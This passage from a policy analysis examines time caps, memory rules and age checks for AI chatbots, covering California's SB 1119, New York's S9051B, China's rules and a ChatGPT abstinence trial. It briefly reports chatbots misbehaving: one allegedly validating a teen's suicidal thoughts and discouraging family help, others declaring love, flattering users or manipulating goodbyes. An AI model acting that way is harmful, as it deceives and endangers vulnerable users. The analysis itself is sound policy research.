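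Automatic deletion, which California makes the default for children's chats, tends to preserve what a person repeats and lose what they say only once. If a service deletes everything after seven days, a user in a delusional spiral who talks about the false belief every day keeps renewing the record of it, while a single mention of wanting to die disappears after a week. Deletion also destroys the transcripts that let families, courts and researchers work out what happened. Its clearest benefit is privacy, along with some protection for people who have moved on from an idea and don't want the chatbot to revive it.

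### Bringing the history back

None of these designs stops users from pasting an old conversation into a new one. A memory limit works best on people who aren't trying to get around it, such as a user who would have let the subject drop if the chatbot hadn't raised it.

Companies have also made it easier for users to move their history from one chatbot to another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic let new users copy and paste their memories from ChatGPT into Claude. Google's Gemini accepts memories too, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload an entire chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. The import can take up to a day, and the user can keep chatting in the meantime.

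These tools are convenient for anyone who wants to change provider, but they weaken the accidental protection of a new chatbot not knowing the user's history. Gemini was probably able to help Brooks because it had none of his conversations with ChatGPT. A user who imports everything before asking for a second opinion may get the same opinion from the new chatbot.

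## Time limits set by law, from online games to chatbots

A company can drop its own limit at any time, as Microsoft did with Bing, and the limit doesn't apply to its rivals. A law can in principle fix both weaknesses. From July 2027 California will cap how long children can talk to a chatbot unless a parent changes the setting, and China and New York have also passed rules for chatbots that act like people. These rules are too new for their effects to have been measured. The closest evidence comes from online games, which China and South Korea restricted for minors years earlier, with little sign of success.

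### China's limits on gaming

In November 2019 China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day on weekdays and three hours a day on weekends and holidays, and barred them from playing between 10pm and 8am, according to TechSpot. That allowed about 13.5 hours in an ordinary week. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

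*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the 2019 rule had reduced heavy play. The study used anonymous records from Unity, an American company that makes software for building games. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that the records covered 7.04 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion accounts. They came from tens of thousands of games, according to the University of York (2023), which led the research.

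The researchers compared heavy play before and after the rule and found no credible fall. Accounts were somewhat more likely to play heavily afterwards, but the increase was smaller than a doubling, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest change worth taking seriously. The result also held for the 2021 rule. A change much smaller than a doubling could matter to public health, but the high threshold doesn't explain why they found no fall, because the estimate went up.

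The main weakness is that the records don't separate minors from adults. If minors accounted for a fifth of heavy play and the rule cut theirs in half, total heavy play would fall by only 10%, and a modest rise among adults could offset that drop. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule didn't transform Chinese gaming as a whole, but weak evidence about how much teenagers played.

There were also far more accounts than China has inhabitants, so accounts are a poor match for people. Each account averaged less than three hours of play over the whole study, but someone who played heavily across several games might have looked like several light players. The full title of *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* limits the claim to "one segment of the video games industry". The rule may have worked better in other segments if companies there checked ages more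 strictly.

### Borrowed accounts and exempt devices

A minor can get round an age limit by playing on an adult's account, even if the account requires facial recognition, because a grandparent can pass the check and then hand over the phone. Fortune (2021) describes a suspected case in which someone performed an impressive feat in a Tencent game at 3 a.m. on a Monday. The account belonged to a person in their sixties, and people online suspected that a child had been playing. Tencent found that the account had passed 17 facial-recognition checks that year, but it couldn't establish who had been holding the phone.

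From November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6am. Korean studies found little lasting change in either internet use or sleep, although a night-time ban looks better suited to protecting sleep than a daily allowance, which a child can use up at any hour. Children could log in with a parent's details, and the ban didn't cover most smartphone games, which became much more popular during that decade.

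The South Korean government announced the repeal in August 2021. It cited the move to phones and the right of children and their families to decide for themselves. It kept a scheme that lets families ask for a block at hours they choose. Earlier that summer, Microsoft had made one version of Minecraft adults-only in South Korea instead of building a block for the six hours of the night that the rule covered, so Korean children lost access to that version at all hours.

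The results from both countries do not show whether a time limit helps a child who actually has to obey it. They do suggest that a law's effect depends heavily on how well companies can identify minors and on which devices and services the law exempts. Both problems also arise with chatbots.

### California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. If a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators.

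A typical Character.AI user would never have chatted long enough in a day to see a notice that appears after three hours. OpenAI's own reminder for teenagers appears after 90 minutes.

The same year, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom thought it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use and promised to work on a replacement. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Child-safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to OpenAI's role in writing its own rules, and the two sponsors put it on hold. Legislators borrowed much of the measure's framework for SB 1119.

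### The time limits in Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the other bills on children's internet use that he signed along with it. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a California State Senate press release, the law's backers say they hope no other child will die because of a chatbot.

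Most duties in the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), take effect on 1 July 2027. A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. It must also turn off push notifications and persistent memory. Only a parent who has linked an account to the child's can change these settings.

The final law has the same time limits as the version that the Assembly committee analysed on 1 July, but it no longer requires companies to delete children's chats within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to let the chatbot remember them. The Assembly amended the bill on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The final law instead requires a company to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, or if it has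 warned a parent of an imminent danger.

The memory rule has exceptions. A chatbot can still use information it needs to keep the child safe, which leaves room for something like OpenAI's safety summaries. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can apparently leave memory on if it has effective safeguards. It can either stop the chatbot from using memory to revive risky subjects or adopt "research-backed technical controls", for which the law's example is a limit on multi-turn conversations. California therefore treats long conversations as a problem because they can affect the model's behaviour, as well as because they take up the child's time.

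Two hours a day comes to 14 hours a week, almost exactly what China allowed for games under its 2019 rule. But California's limit is looser in two ways besides the parental override. It has no night-time rule, so a teenager could spend both hours between midnight and 3am. The daily total also covers only the chatbots under one company's control, so a teenager can legally spend two hours a day on each company's chatbots.

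Under China's 2021 gaming rule, every game is open to minors for the same hour, so a child gains no time by switching games. Closing all chatbots at night would work the same way, and companies would not have to share usage records. It would help sleep more than a daily limit would, though South Korea's experience suggests that the closure would have to cover every device.

The session cap adds less than it seems to because the law doesn't define how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. A one-minute break might be enough, in which case a child who uses the full two hours would get only one brief interruption. The law also makes no exception to the time limits for a child in crisis when the hour runs out. A separate duty to refer the child to a crisis service still applies, but a company that simply cut the conversation off could cause the kind of abrupt ending that Morrin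 warns about.

These limits should still work better than TikTok's, because TikTok lets teenagers enter the passcode, while California leaves the decision to a parent. The default also applies when parents do nothing. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, made this argument to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointing out that parents can't realistically keep up with every new control.

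SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Its vaguer replacement requires usage reminders and a notice that the child is talking to an AI, repeated "periodically during extended interactions". The replacement starts in July 2027, but the text doesn't delay the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so state law may not require companies to show minors any break reminder for six months.

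### Which chatbots the California law covers

California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The Assembly committee's analysis concludes that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. A teenager who runs out of time on a role-play app and opens ChatGPT would therefore face the same limits there, but the two-hour allowance would start over.

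Adam's Law would probably displace use differently from Character.AI's ban, after which some teenagers went looking for small, unfiltered apps. Under the law, the easiest next step is another mainstream service that has to follow the same safety rules. In the formula for harm averted, s might be high because switching is so easy, but k should be about 1 or a little lower. Total use might barely fall, though few teenagers would have a reason to seek out something worse.

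The definition excludes customer-service bots, internal productivity tools, video-game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. Colleges and employers don't count as operators if they offer a chatbot only to their own students or staff. The video-game exemption could matter most, because teenagers already play games and a game character can be a friend or a romantic partner. A determined teenager could also download a model and run it at home, where no company would track how long they used it.

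Small developers have to obey the time limits too. Noé Campo of Seewa AI, for example, would face a penalty of up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one. But companies with annual revenue under $500 million don't need an independent audit before 2032. Prosecutors would have to find violations on small sites through complaints or their own searches, and some of the developers live abroad, so the services with the weakest safeguards will probably get the least scrutiny.

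Companies can avoid nearly all of these duties by banning children. A company that does so must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method, but it doesn't need the time limits, the crisis protocol for children or the audits. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 for fear of a total ban. The new law doesn't impose one, but a ban may be the cheapest way to comply for a company with few young users.

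### China's and New York's rules for chatbots

China published draft rules on "anthropomorphic interactive AI" in the last days of 2025, aimed at addiction and other psychological harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026) call them a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had initially focused on controlling content. The draft required services to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. It also required companion services to offer an easy way to leave and forbade designs that trap users. These requirements address the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas found in companion apps.

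China issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that they cover AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions. Services must not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, provokes extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that the final text has specific requirements on emotional dependency and addiction.

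China limits children to three hours of online games a week, but the draft would only suggest that they stop after two hours with a chatbot. Regulators may have chosen the milder rule to protect useful services or a growing industry. The draft's definition of the services it covers could also leave out some risky conversations. It plainly includes services built for emotional companionship, but it is less clear whether it includes a general assistant that a user gradually turns into a confidant.

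New York's legislature focused on how chatbots behave. Its first law, part of the 2025 state budget, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line (WSKG, 2025). On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of Adam's Law does.

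The new law prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include suggesting that the chatbot is human, implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, presenting its output as personal opinion, and flattering the user. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a court could order a company to pay damages, shut the chatbot down or destroy data.

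| Law | In force | Rule on time | Who gets the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Reminder every three hours | Known minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | One hour a session and two hours a day | Minors, unless a parent changes the settings |
| China, human-like AI | July 2026 | Break prompt after two hours, in the draft | Users in general, with extra rules for minors |
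| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Regulates behaviour instead | Minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |

New York's approach is the closest of these to the change in Britain's gas supply. Teenagers can talk to the chatbot for as long as they like, but it isn't allowed to pretend to love them. The ban applies "at any point" in a conversation, so a model that behaves well for 20 turns but says it loves the user at turn 300 still breaks the rule. This gives companies a legal reason to prevent drift in long conversations.

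But a gas company could replace the gas, while AI companies can't yet guarantee how a model will behave. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes declared love or friendship when researchers replayed the worst stretches of real conversations. That should happen much less often with ordinary teenagers, but no company could be confident that it would never happen. California only requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against a similar list of behaviours.

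New York's definition is also broader. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it can meet social needs. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes three exemptions: one for customer service, one for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and one for internal business use. The first two apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other subjects, which closes one of the ways to avoid regulation that California leaves open. A homework helper that will also discuss a break-up doesn't qualify, and neither does a conversational character in a video game.

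### Checking ages without collecting identities

All these protections depend on companies knowing which users are minors. California addresses this mainly through a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which lets parents enter a child's age when they set up the child's phone or computer. From 2027, the device will send apps the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult) but not the user's name. Developers must treat this signal as the main evidence of age, so they can't claim they didn't know a user was a minor.

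The system collects much less personal information than a scan of an identity card, but its accuracy depends on the person who set up the device. A teenager who has an adult's old phone, or who set up a laptop alone, may appear to be an adult. A company can instead apply the child protections to everybody, but adults would then also have a two-hour limit until the company actually knew they weren't children. Few companies with popular chatbots are likely to choose that.

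New York requires companies to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Adults who refuse every method can still use a chatbot, but without the prohibited features. These rules answer part of the privacy objection. They may not reassure people like the user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study who left a platform over face verification, because they would have to trust the company to delete the scan.

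Borrowed accounts could do more damage with chatbots than with games. A child who plays on a grandparent's account gets the same game for longer, but one who uses a parent's chatbot account gets adult replies, no time limit, no crisis protocol for children and perhaps a memory full of the parent's worries. A strict time limit gives children another reason to borrow an account, so it could weaken the law's other protections. Companies could reduce that incentive by making the limit less abrupt or by giving parents an easy way to grant extra time for schoolwork.

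### Whether legislators acted too soon

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, argued that California was replacing SB 243 despite having "no empirical record" on which to judge it. The law's main duties had only just taken effect, and companies don't have to send their first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. The objection is fair, especially since the three-hour reminder will be gone before those reports arrive.

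Supporters replied by citing cases of harm. The Assembly committee's analysis lists deaths and violent attacks in which a chatbot allegedly played a part, and it quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general about chatbots that groomed children or encouraged them to keep secrets from their parents. Waiting for a trial could mean more such cases. In New York, more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental-health practitioners endorsed S9051B, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill.

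These cases support the rules on content much better than they support a two-hour cap. Adam Raine's parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. A cap might have reduced the number of those replies, but each would have taken only seconds to read. The committee's analysis doesn't test whether two hours is a better limit than one or four, so the numbers seem to be reasonable guesses.

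A time limit based on a guess would be easier to defend if the law made it easy to check. The July version of the bill would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report. The final law has neither provision. The auditor's report must include the tests a company used to see whether its safeguards worked, but the first audits aren't due until 2029, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies could help considerably by publishing how many children reach the limit, how many parents lift it and how children's use at night changes.

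TechNet also objected to setting a single limit for very different products. A one-hour limit might suit a role-play app but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old needs for school. The parental override solves this for families who use it, but not for a teenager whose parents won't link an account. TechNet preferred to let each company set limits after assessing its own risks. Those limits would fit the product better, but the decision would be left to a business that profits from longer use.

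The Business Council of New York State made a sharper version of the complaint in May, writing that the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law bans certain features rather than chatbots themselves, so a company can keep serving minors with a version that lacks those features. Companies may not choose to do so, however. Microsoft's handling of Minecraft in South Korea shows that excluding minors can be easier than adapting a product for them, and Character.AI has already excluded them from open-ended chat.

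Opponents may also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Assembly committee's staff think that text a model generates on its own isn't protected human expression. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. A time limit may be easier to defend than a ban on flattery because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. But it also cuts off harmless conversations, and children have some right to receive information.

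Some supporters thought the California bill was too narrow, including Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that wanted it to cover users of every age. California's one-hour limit would not have applied to Allan Brooks or to a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, because both were adults. Extending the limit to adults would reach more of the people known to have been harmed, but it would also restrict hundreds of millions of others, and adults have no parent who can lift it.

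## What limits cost ordinary users

A limit on adults would mostly interrupt people who are in no danger, so its value depends partly on what they lose. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 trial that paid ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants. Two weeks without them made people slightly less lonely and didn't measurably change how long they worked. But a cap would still allow most of the use that the trial prevented, and the long conversations it cut short would include a lot of coding, writing and study.

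### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a comparison, one day. Because everyone had signed up to abstain, the two groups probably had more similar expectations than if the comparison group had kept using AI as usual.

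Participants in the trial had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop using it in exchange for $40 a week. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so this was a trial of ordinary users.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers every device, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone. It couldn't detect other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on people to admit using them. Among people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had complied fully, with an $80 bonus at stake.

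The participants answered five surveys about their loneliness, mood and well-being, and shorter daily ones about whom they had seen and how long they had worked. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, like moving someone from the middle of 100 people ranked by loneliness down about four places. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and people felt they had slightly more social support. Mood, general well-being and working time did not measurably change.

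The loneliness result is not very secure. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects three times as large, and the one-day group lost more people before the final survey (26% against 14%), perhaps because they had less money at stake. An analysis that adjusted for these dropouts gave a similar estimate. The average difference in time spent socialising over the two weeks could be due to chance, even though the paper's abstract says people spent significantly more time socialising. The gap between the groups did widen significantly as the days went by.

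Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but nearly 30% of the original participants were missing from the data. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the other participants. The usage records that some participants shared don't confirm this, since the difference between the groups was well within the range of chance.

Some participants replaced the chatbot with other people, asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers about their social lives mentioned this, while 18.8% described seeking more company or longer conversations. About 42% said their social interactions had improved, about as many noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones.

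The researchers report much less in the main text about what people found harder. Working time doesn't show whether people struggled, because someone can work the same hours and get less done, and the researchers didn't measure output. Two weeks later, the abstainers felt more competent than the comparison group, so abstaining doesn't seem to have left them feeling helpless, but they had their assistants back by then. Zhao and colleagues doubt that giving up AI completely is practical or desirable. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not reflect well on its product.

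### Why abstaining differs from a cap

The trial's benefit may come from giving up brief exchanges that a cap would still allow. If people became less lonely because they asked a sister for a recipe instead of a chatbot, the exchange they gave up was only one or two turns long. A two-hour daily limit would almost never block it.

The time people said they spent on AI each day didn't predict how much they benefited from stopping, but how long they had held an account did. If long hours with a chatbot made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People are poor judges of their own screen time, which could hide a real relationship, but the result doesn't support the idea that cutting the longest days would make ordinary users less lonely.

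The trial probably understates how much users lose when they lose access. Anyone who valued their assistant at more than $40 a week would have turned the offer down, but a cap applies to them too. That group would include many people whose jobs depend on the assistant.

The trial also made rival assistants much harder to reach than one company's limit would. For anyone who complied, the share of use that moved elsewhere (s in the formula for harm averted) stayed close to zero. The trial therefore resembles a law covering every chatbot more than it resembles Bing's turn cap, which users could get around with one click.

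The trial also can't show how a break affects someone in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated rate of psychosis and mania, we would expect less than one case among 625 people.

### Who has long conversations

Most conversations are short, even among regular users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had each held at least 100 conversations. The average conversation had six turns, and the average person sent about four messages a day over roughly two years. Such a person would rarely come near Bing's original limit of 50 turns a day. Conversation lengths varied enormously, though, so a small share ran far beyond the average.

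Conversations may be getting longer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of eight turns per conversation in a new collection, compared with two in a pair of older public ones. It seems to count each message as a turn, so the medians would be four exchanges and one. The collections cover different people, so the comparison can't show how much any one person's habits have changed.

Many long conversations are about coding. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, randomly sampled 100 conversations with at least 20 turns from ShareGPT, a public collection. Coding made up 43% of them and creative writing 16%. By contrast, programming accounted for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

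Much of that gap probably exists because users choose which conversations to put on ShareGPT, and people are likely to share a debugging session more readily than a conversation about their divorce. The ChatGPT figures have the opposite bias. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its statistics leave out company accounts and its coding tool, Codex, and so probably understate technical work.

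Students would also hit a cap often. Tutoring made up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that coursework was about as common as paid work. They recruited through an online piecework website that many students use, so coursework's share may be lower among the general public.

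*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compared the average length of conversations on different subjects. Tutoring and health or self-care averaged 3.1 turns, relationships and personal reflection 3.0, and brainstorming 2.9. Translation averaged 1.4 and image requests 1.1. These averages suggest that a turn counter could not reliably distinguish someone revising for an exam from someone confiding in the chatbot, though they provide little evidence about conversations of 50 turns.

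Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. Work-related conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those about tasks from the worst-paid third.

Emotional support and role-play account for a smaller share of use on general assistants, but some of those conversations are very long. Of the conversations Karnam and colleagues studied, 6.4% had role-play as their topic and 5.7% had mental health. Conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion used to be shorter than other conversations, but by mid-2025 they were about as long.

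Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that only 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional or personal exchanges. Conversations with 50 or more user messages covered subjects including psychological trauma, conflicts at work, AI consciousness and creative projects. Longer counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the user hadn't come for that. The company didn't examine delusions or extreme use, so its generally reassuring findings don't cover the cases that limits are meant for.

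*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that transcripts that users of the companion app Replika donated to researchers averaged 564 turns, though a few very long ones raised the average. A 50-turn cap on a companion app would mainly interrupt relationships, while the same cap on a general assistant would also interrupt many programmers, writers and students.

### Why a limit costs a long task more

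Someone who asks how long to boil an egg will never reach a cap. But by turn 40 of a long task, the context holds the user's requirements, the drafts they rejected and the decisions they made. If a cap resets the context, the user has to explain enough of this again for the model to continue.

Suppose a task needs 40 turns of useful work, and the user spends three more turns explaining it again after every reset. Both numbers are invented. With a cap of 30 turns, the user resets once and needs 43 turns. With a cap of 15, the total is 49. With a cap of five, each new session leaves only two turns for useful work, so the total rises to 94. With the same three-turn explanations, a 13-turn blog post would take 25 turns under a five-turn cap. The number of extra turns rises steeply as the cap gets close to the number of turns it takes to explain the task.

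Laban and Hayashi's experiments suggest that starting a new conversation can also improve the work when a model has lost track of the task, but a service can recommend this without imposing a cap.

Persistent memory would reduce the need to explain things again after a reset, but it can also carry a delusion into the next session. A service would have to store work context differently from delusional beliefs to make resets easy for workers and still effective for people in delusional spirals.

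A daily time cap can also stop users in the middle of a task. A student who reaches a two-hour limit with half an essay written can't get around it by starting a new conversation and explaining the essay again, and has to finish without the chatbot or switch to another one. Working without the chatbot might be good for the student's education, but losing it halfway through an essay is disruptive.

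The service also has to decide whether a time limit includes the gaps between messages. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues studied averaged only six turns but lasted 16.6 hours on average from the first message to the last, because people leave a conversation and come back to it. A timer that ran continuously would cut off someone who asked a question at breakfast and a follow-up at dinner.

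Turn caps can fail to limit AI agents, which can work for a long time on one instruction. When people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a blog post, the median session contained a single human prompt. A turn cap would never affect that session, but a time cap that counted the agent's working time could stop it while nobody was chatting.

For people who want advice or support, the harm from a limit depends on what other help they can get. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations on Claude asked for guidance about the user's own life, including questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If a cap stops one of them halfway through a conversation, they may have nowhere else to get advice.

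The advice isn't always good. Anthropic's software classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Someone who loses the last half hour of a conversation about a partner may therefore sometimes be better off. A daily limit also takes away far less than a ban like the one that left some Character.AI users grieving for their companions.

### How many people a cap interrupts

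A simple example shows how many other people a cap might interrupt for each person it is meant to reach. Assume the following about a chatbot with a million weekly users:

- **Size of the group at risk:** 700 people, or 0.07%, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025.
- **People interrupted:** the cap affects 1% of users, or 10,000 people, at least once a week. This is a guess.
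- **Share of the group reached:** the 10,000 include half of the 700. This is also a guess.

The cap then reaches 350 people in the group and interrupts 9,650 others, or about 28 others for each person reached. In general:

others interrupted per person reached = a ÷ (p × h) − 1

Here a is the share of all users that the cap affects, p is the share of users at risk, and h is the share of those at-risk users that the cap reaches. The table changes one assumption at a time.

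| Assumption | People at risk reached | Others interrupted | Others per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 350 | 9,650 | 28 |
| The cap affects 10% of users | 350 | 99,650 | 285 |
| The cap reaches 90% of the group | 630 | 9,370 | 15 |
| The cap reaches 10% of the group | 70 | 9,930 | 142 |
| The group is half as large | 175 | 9,825 | 56 |
| The group is 0.37% of users | 1,850 | 8,150 | 4 |

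A limit can affect a much larger share of users than of conversations. Microsoft's figure of about 1% for long Bing conversations, for example, is a share of conversations, not of people. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the long ones were spread evenly, nearly 10% of users would have at least one that week. If a few heavy users had most of the long conversations, the share of users affected would be much lower.

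The last row uses a wider definition of risk. In the same post as the 0.07% figure, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding all three gives 0.37%, which is too high because some people belong to more than one group. A cap might help some of these groups much more than others. Someone who stays up all night with a companion might benefit from a forced stop, while someone with suicidal thoughts might need the conversation to continue until they reach another source of help.

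The cap may not help all 350 people it reaches in the group. If it helped a tenth of them, it would interrupt about 276 people outside the group for each person it helped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time each interruption takes. At five seconds each, about the time needed to dismiss a reminder, the 276 interruptions would take 23 minutes in total. At five minutes each they would take 23 hours, and at an hour each they would take 276 hours, or about seven working weeks.

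Most people would accept the loss of 23 minutes of other people's time to spare someone a psychotic episode, and many would accept 276 hours. But the calculation assumes the reminder and the cap succeed equally often, and a reminder that takes five seconds to dismiss probably helps far fewer than one person in ten. The total is also very large on a popular service. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion, so a cap that affected 1% of them would interrupt over ten million people.

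### Limits triggered by signs of risk

A service could interrupt people only when their messages suggest that something is wrong. For rare conditions, this may not be much more precise than a universal cap, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates.

The next table applies the 88% detection rate of the program from the *AI Psychosis* experiments and an assumed 3% false-alarm rate to the same million users. It also shows a rule that interrupts users only if they have reached the cap and the program has flagged them.

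| Rule | People at risk reached | People at risk missed | Others interrupted | Others per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 350 | 350 | 9,650 | 28 |
| Detector alone | 616 | 84 | About 30,000 | 49 |
| Cap and detector together | 308 | 392 | About 290 | 1 |

The detector reaches far more of the people at risk than the cap does, but it also interrupts three times as many people who are not at risk. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7% to match the cap's ratio of 28. Requiring both signs removes nearly all the needless interruptions and reaches almost as many people at risk as the cap alone.

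The combined rule probably wouldn't do quite that well. Long conversations include a lot of fiction, role-play and talk about AI consciousness, which a detector could easily misclassify as delusion. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless long conversations instead of 3%, the rule would interrupt about six others for each person reached, still far fewer than 28. The larger problem is that the rule misses 392 people, many of whom would have short but frequent conversations, like the heaviest user in the logs of delusional spirals.

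A false alarm from a detector can hurt a user more than an interruption from a cap that applies to everyone, because it implies that something is wrong with them. Some Claude users resented the long conversation reminder for this reason. Unlike a cap, which needs only a counter, a detector also requires the service to analyse what people write about their state of mind.

Monitoring the chatbot's behaviour instead would avoid some of these problems. A service could act when the chatbot claims to be sentient or ascribes grand significance to something, both of which Moore and colleagues linked to longer conversations. The service would not have to judge the user's mental health, and it could start by correcting the chatbot. Role-play is an exception, because a character may declare love or claim to be alive as part of a story the user asked for.

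How a service responds when it detects a risk matters as much as how accurately it detects it. If the service ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, people who want to keep talking may learn not to mention it. The detector would then miss more of them, and the chatbot would lose information it needs to respond well. Offering help while leaving the conversation open gives people less reason to hide what they are feeling.

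### Limits that parents or users choose

Parents know things that software can't detect, such as whether a child has an exam tomorrow or has stopped sleeping. They can allow an extra hour for an essay and refuse one for a role-play at midnight, so limits set by attentive parents should cause few needless interruptions. But parental limits don't cover children whose parents never link an account, unless the limit is on by default, as in California. Some of those children may have the least support at home.

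Limits that people choose for themselves cause the least unwanted interruption, because users ask for them and can usually change them. A programmer can leave the limit off, and someone who keeps losing sleep can set it for 11pm. Such limits don't help people who, like Allan Brooks, see no problem. Friends or relatives may notice the problem first, but they can't set a limit on another adult's account.

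The abstinence trial is the closest test of a limit that adults agree to in advance. Participants had a program to block the services and stood to lose $80, yet almost one in five of those who finished the two weeks broke the rule at least once. People who set a limit with no money at stake and an override button on the screen will probably break it more often.
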